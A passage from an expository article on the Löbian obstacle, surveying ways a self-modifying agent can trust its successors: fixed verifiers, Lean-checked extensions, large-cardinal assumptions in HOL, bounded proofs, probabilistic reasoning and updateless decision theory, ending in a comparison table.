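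Hamkins also rejects the idea that self-reference makes a theory unnatural. Russell's paradox and Cantor's proof that some infinite sets are larger than others use the same diagonal method as Gödel's sentences. Hamkins considers "natural" too vague to settle the question and wants mathematicians to replace it with precise properties. He adds that the apparent linear order among natural theories may partly reflect the tools that set theorists use. Their usual methods for building one model from another leave the truths of arithmetic unchanged, so set theorists can never use them to show that two theories have incomparable consistency strengths.

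Fallenstein's variant of the consistency chain comes close to Hamkins's cautious rule. In this variant, C_n asserts that C_{n+1} is consistent unless n codes a proof that C_0 is inconsistent. The definition is still self-referential, but it is reasonable to withdraw trust after finding such a proof. Unlike the cautious lists, this version lets every parent prove its successor's theory consistent.

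## Ways to trust successors without reversing the chain

Both working descending chains supply the step in the licensing argument from "the successor's theory proves that this action is safe" to "this action is safe". The parent has to prove this step in its own theory, for every action at once and with certainty. If designers relax one of these demands, the agent may not need a chain.

### A verifier that never changes

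The designers can prove the line of successors safe themselves instead of requiring the agent to do it. Fallenstein and Kumar, in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, give the example of an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with an updated version. It installs an update only if a proof shows that the update leaves the file alone until the next replacement, and a comparison of the code shows that the update either keeps the same replacement mechanism, including the proof checker, or has none.

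If the checker uses PA, the designers can verify this system in T_1, which contains PA's soundness schema. The first version leaves the file alone until it installs a second, which it does only with a proof in PA that the second version will leave the file alone too. Since PA's theorems are true, the second version will do so. It also follows the same rule for installing a successor, so the argument repeats for every later version. An endless line of successors therefore requires only one level of the ascending progression, whereas the countdown uses one level per successor.

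The goal must be one that each version can secure before it hands over, such as "the file is never overwritten", since the file is safe if no version overwrites it. The goal "the button is pressed some day" doesn't qualify, because every version could leave the button to the next, as in the procrastination paradox. The designers would have to set what amounts to a deadline, by requiring a version to press the button before any handover.

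The system also can't change its checker, even to check the same proofs faster. Milawa, a theorem prover that Fallenstein and Kumar discuss, can replace its whole proof checker if it has a proof that the new checker accepts only statements the old one could already prove. As with ZF and ZFC, such a proof would not let a parent conclude that the statements are true, but Milawa's rule doesn't require that conclusion. If the first checker is sound, so are all the later ones.

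A frozen checker may have little practical downside. John Harrison reviewed many proposals for speeding up provers by verifying faster procedures, and found no case where this made an infeasible proof technique feasible, though some of the speedups were large. However, Fallenstein and Kumar mention a library for this kind of reasoning that was instrumental in the formal proof of the four-colour theorem.

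A more serious restriction is that comparing code works only when the successor is a new version of the same program. Suppose an agent orders parts for a different kind of machine, or sets up a factory that will design its own controllers. The new machine won't contain the old replacement mechanism, so the agent has to reason about whether the new machine's proofs can be trusted, and the Löbian obstacle returns.

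### An outside system that approves each change

The checker can also be outside the system that changes. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) proposes this for programming languages in which a running program can rewrite the rules that execute it. Researchers built several such languages in the 1980s and found it very hard to prove anything about them. Mitchell Wand later showed that in one such setting, two pieces of code are interchangeable only if they are identical apart from variable names.

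Amin's remedy is to admit a change only together with evidence that it is acceptable. A person, a language model or a search procedure can propose the change, and nobody needs to trust the proposer, because a small trusted program checks the evidence. (Amin calls this program a gate, but it is unrelated to the gates ψ(n) of the descending chains.)

In the main example, the evidence is a proof in Lean, a proof assistant whose small core program, the kernel, checks every step. The proof must show that the change is a conservative extension, which here means that it preserves the language's existing behavior. One admitted change lets a number act as a function that multiplies. The expression (2 3 4) then evaluates to 24, while (+ 1 2) still evaluates to 3. The system rejects a change that would double every numerical result, because (+ 1 2) would become 6, so no proof of conservativity exists.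 The rules for admitting changes can also be modified, but only if the checker one level up accepts the modification.

*climber*, a Lean project from the same collection, applies the method to theories. It starts with T₀, a small system of propositional logic that contains no arithmetic. A language model proposes a new axiom schema and a certificate, which is a Lean proof that every instance of the schema is true. If the certificate passes, the schema is added to the theory. A general theorem, also proved in Lean, shows that every theory built this way proves only true formulas.

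One such schema is Peirce's law, "if (if p implies q, then p), then p". It holds in ordinary two-valued logic, but T₀ does not prove it. The project shows this with three truth values, 0, ½ and 1. An implication has the value 1 if its second part is at least as high as its first, and otherwise it has the second part's value. Every theorem of T₀ always has the value 1. But if p is ½ and q is 0, "p implies q" is 0, so "if p implies q, then p" is 1, and the law is ½.

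A typical run admits Peirce's law and two other classical principles, one of which is that a statement follows from its double negation. Any one of the three turns T₀ into full classical propositional logic, so adding the other two makes no more ordinary formulas provable.

The project also contains a step of the kind that Turing and Feferman studied. It extends T₀ with the schema "if T₀ proves φ, then φ", using the soundness theorem for T₀ as the certificate. The extended theory proves that T₀ is consistent. T₀ cannot prove this itself because it has a symbol for its own provability but no rules for using that symbol, which is a simpler reason than the one Gödel's theorem gives. The project's description calls the result a one-rung skeleton and outlines how to add further levels.

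However many levels the system adds, it can never prove a theorem that Lean's own theory cannot. This is because Lean proves each extended theory sound, and a theory that fully trusts another already proves everything the other does. The system also cannot admit an axiom asserting that Lean is sound, because the certificate would be a proof in Lean of Lean's own soundness. A mathematician who keeps accepting stronger theories has no such fixed limit. For a self-modifying agent, this arrangement is another fixed verifier, with Lean's theory in place of PA. The agent can change almost anything about its substrate, including its logic, but it still cannot replace Lean.

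### An assumption that can be spent only once

Fallenstein and Kumar wanted a system that could replace its checker as well, given only a proof that the new version was safe. They used higher-order logic (HOL), in which variables can range over functions and sets, and the proof assistant HOL4. They described HOL inside itself, so that the "outer" HOL could prove theorems about proofs in the "inner" HOL.

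Outer HOL cannot prove inner HOL sound on its own, so the proof also assumes that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. This assumption supplies a set large enough to contain a model of inner HOL.

1. If inner HOL proves φ, then φ is true in every model of inner HOL, including this one.
2. A program works through φ piece by piece and proves that φ means the same in the model as it does outside.
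3. So φ is true.

A successor that relies on inner HOL cannot reuse the assumption of an inaccessible cardinal to trust its own successor, because proofs in inner HOL may use only the ordinary axioms. Inner proofs can be allowed to assume one such cardinal, but outer HOL then needs two, one larger than the other. In general, allowing n nested cardinals in inner HOL requires n + 1 in outer HOL, so the countdown recurs, with one fewer cardinal available at each step.

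Their repair leaves the number open. Let LCA(t) say that there are t nested inaccessible cardinals, and let Safe(t, v) say that version v, with any later versions it permits, behaves safely for t updates. The system installs v only if it has a proof in inner HOL of this statement:

*for every t, if LCA(t), then Safe(t, v).*

A system with this rule can prove the same statement about itself.

1. For t = 0, it is enough to verify the system's behaviour before any update.
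2. For t + 1, assume LCA(t + 1), and suppose the system installs v. It then has an inner proof that LCA(t) implies Safe(t, v) for every t.
3. LCA(t + 1) provides a model of inner HOL in which LCA(t) is true, so Safe(t, v) holds.
4. Installing v took one update and v is safe for t more, so the system is safe for t + 1 updates.

Each update uses up one cardinal and leaves one fewer update to justify. Because the two numbers fall together, the system can approve a version with the same rule and theory. The designers have to accept LCA(t) for every t. The existence of a Mahlo cardinal, a still larger kind of infinite set, would guarantee this, but that assumption is much stronger than the argument needs. Fallenstein and Kumar implemented the reasoning in HOL4 and left the self-modifying system itself for later work.

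Fallenstein had earlier used a similar device in plain arithmetic. It adds to PA a name κ for an unspecified number, with the axioms "if κ > 0 and this theory proves φ, then φ holds with κ − 1 in place of κ", and requires an agent to prove that its actions are safe for κ steps. From a successor's proof, the parent can conclude only that the successor's action is safe for κ − 1 steps. But the successor acts one step later, so this covers the parent's own κ steps, and the parent can license an exact copy of itself. The axioms are true whichever number κ names, by induction. They hold trivially if κ is 0, and if all the theorems are true when κ is n, the axioms are true when κ is n + 1. An action that is safe for κ steps, whatever κ is, is safe forever, so the method suits Π1 goals such as "the world is never destroyed" but not "the button is pressed some day". The method also adds little trust.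 Replacing κ with 0 turns every new axiom into a theorem of PA, so any statement the theory proves that doesn't mention κ is already provable in PA, and the theory can't prove Goodstein's theorem.

### Trusting only short proofs

Another way to weaken the problem line is to limit the length of the proofs. The successor's code rejects any proof longer than N symbols, and the parent needs only this:

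*for every action b, if T proves in at most N symbols that b is safe, then b is safe.*

For any particular N, T can prove this about itself by going through the finitely many proofs of at most N symbols, just as PA can for a single proof. The method needs no new axiom, leaves the theory unchanged, and works for goals of every form.

But this parent has done all of its successor's thinking in advance, which the licensing argument was supposed to avoid. It would also have to read an absurd number of symbols. With an alphabet of 20 symbols, reading 10²⁴ symbols would cover all strings of up to 17 symbols, and hardly any statement has a proof that short. The successor would then have to license its own successor with a proof of at most 17 symbols.

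Pavel Pudlák showed in the 1980s that a theory like PA can rule out contradictions of up to N symbols with a proof whose length grows only polynomially in N. Each N still needs its own proof. Every proof has some length, so a single proof covering every N would be full trust in T, which Löb's theorem rules out. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited resources, so limiting an agent's resources does not by itself remove the obstacle.

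The parent's proof is reassuring only to someone who already trusts T, because an inconsistent theory can also prove that it has no short contradictions. Once N is large enough, it can do so very quickly by using its contradiction.

### Replacing proof with probability

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) recounts Stuart Armstrong's 2013 observation that Löb's theorem fails for agents that reason with probabilities. Here □φ means that the agent gives φ a probability of at least, say, 99 per cent, rather than that it can prove φ.

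The usual proof of Löb's theorem then breaks at property (c), which goes from □φ to □□φ. An agent that assigns φ a probability of exactly 99 per cent may not be able to be sure that it does. It can be nearly certain that the probability is above 98.9 per cent, or above 98.99 per cent, but it must always allow some margin below 99 per cent, and the proof works only if there is no margin.

Such an agent can prove a conditional that Löb's theorem would forbid. Suppose it is certain that 0 ≠ 1 and knows that its probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to 1. It can then prove that it gives 0 = 1 a probability below 1 per cent. This lets it prove the sentence "if the agent gives 0 = 1 a probability of at least 99 per cent, then 0 = 1", because the first half is false, and 0 = 1 does not follow.

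This approach gives up the certainty that made proofs attractive, because risks can now accumulate from one rewrite to the next. Designers can limit the total error from self-reference, because they can make the slack at each handover as small as they like. If they allow 1/2000 at the first handover, 1/4000 at the second and half as much each time after that, the total never reaches 1/1000. But the agent can also be mistaken about its successor for ordinary reasons, and nothing in the argument makes that risk shrink.

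Switching from proofs to probabilities removes the obstacle, but it also loses a useful application of Löb's theorem. The theorem can help programs that read each other's code prove that they will cooperate, and the post *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* points out that such results don't carry over directly to probabilities.

The probabilistic system by Paul Christiano and colleagues can reason about its own probabilities, but they can't feasibly be computed. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced logical induction in 2016, which can be computed, though very slowly. It treats the probability of a mathematical statement as the price of a bet on it, and adjusts its prices so that no trader with limited computing power can exploit them indefinitely. In the long run it learns to trust its future self, in the sense that it expects statements to be about as likely as its later prices will indicate.

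That is trust in beliefs, but an agent also needs to trust decisions, and Demski and colleagues explain why logical induction does not provide that. Its early prices can be almost anything, so commitments based on them would be arbitrary. It also has prices for only finitely many statements at a time, and a full description of those prices is longer than any of the statements. This makes it hard to plan for what it will believe later.

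### Agents that see no reason to change themselves

Demski and colleagues drop the requirement to prove actions safe. They say an agent trusts its later self if it would not prefer to modify that later self. They study agents that follow updateless decision theory (UDT), which selects the action the agent would have wanted to commit to before seeing any evidence.

For example, suppose a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $10, and on tails it gives the agent $100 if the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that updates on seeing heads keeps its money. A UDT agent pays, because a commitment to pay is worth $45 on average before the flip. The first agent would want to rewrite itself before the flip so that it would pay, but the UDT agent has no need to because it would pay anyway.

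Demski and colleagues' first theorem concerns a version of UDT that chooses a response to every possible observation in a single calculation. They assume that rewards depend only on the agent's outward behaviour. Any policy that involves self-modification then has an equally good counterpart that behaves the same way without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They find this unsatisfying because the agent settles everything in advance, leaving no later decision to trust.

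The other version of UDT picks one action at a time, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent chooses twice between a green and a red button, with no memory of the other choice. It receives $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks the probability that the other choice is green is below one third, red looks better. It may then end up with $5 instead of $10, which would give it a reason to modify itself.

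The second theorem avoids this problem by assuming that if a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of its actions also looks at least as good. The theorem follows almost entirely from that assumption, which the third theorem replaces with five narrower ones.

| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Fine-Grained Fairness | modifying oneself to make a later choice is worth the same as looking as if one had, and then making that choice anyway |
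| Limited Self-Modification | a modification fixes the response to one other observation and forces no further modification |
| Faith in Joint Argmax | the agent expects "whichever later action is best" to be worth at least as much as the best particular action |
| Action Coordination | the agent is certain that the later action that is best alone is also best in combination with its present one |
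| Knowledge of Decision Procedure | the agent is certain that it will follow its decision rule |

Imagine a robot that could rewire itself with a soldering iron so that it will make a particular choice tomorrow.

1. By fairness, rewiring is worth the same as pretending to rewire and then making that choice anyway.
2. This is worth no more than the best combination of an action today, without rewiring, and a choice tomorrow.
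3. By faith in the argmax, it is no worse to leave tomorrow's choice open as "whichever is best".
4. By coordination, that is the choice the decision rule will make tomorrow, and the robot knows that it will follow the rule.
5. So the best action without rewiring is worth at least as much as rewiring.

The robot never has to know what it will choose tomorrow, which satisfies the Vingean principle. A fourth theorem has the same conclusion but uses a simpler form of the faith assumption and a cruder form of coordination, in which learning one of the robot's choices would never change what is best elsewhere.

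Demski and colleagues describe these results as sketches and acknowledge three weaknesses. The limit on modifications is severe. The agent must calculate expectations about its own expectations, which only an idealised reasoner can do. The faith assumption resembles knowing how good one's next chess move will be before finding it, which nearly violates the Vingean principle.

The conclusion also does not rule out self-modification, since an agent with no strict preference for modifying itself may still do so when modifying and not modifying are equally good. Every expectation is the agent's own, so an agent with badly mistaken beliefs could meet all five assumptions and preserve those beliefs.

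### The options side by side

The table includes the long finite countdown and the two working descending chains for comparison. "No limit" means that every agent can license another. For expected utility, it means that no agent in the line prefers to change the rule.

| Option | Length of line | Soundness | Goals covered | Does the theory stay the same? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown from T_n | n successors | sound | all | no, it weakens at each step |
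| Fixed verifier | no limit | sound if the verifier's theory is | those each version can secure before handing over | yes |
| Approval by Lean | no limit | sound if Lean's theory is | as for the fixed verifier | Lean's does; the system's own can grow below it |
| HOL with LCA(t) | no limit | sound if LCA(t) holds for every t | safety through any number of updates | yes |
| PA with κ | no limit | sound for every value of κ | Π1 | yes |
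| Proofs of up to N symbols | very short if parents check every proof | sound | all | yes, but N may have to fall |
| Expected utility | no limit under the assumptions | does not apply, since the agent relies on beliefs | any expected utility | the decision rule does |
| Gated chain | no limit | proves a false Σ1 statement | all, but with errors about goals that have no deadline | no, though every theory contains each T_k |
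| Consistency chain | no limit | sound if ZFC is consistent | Π1; a 1-consistency version adds Σ1 and Π2 | no, though the ordinal stays the same |
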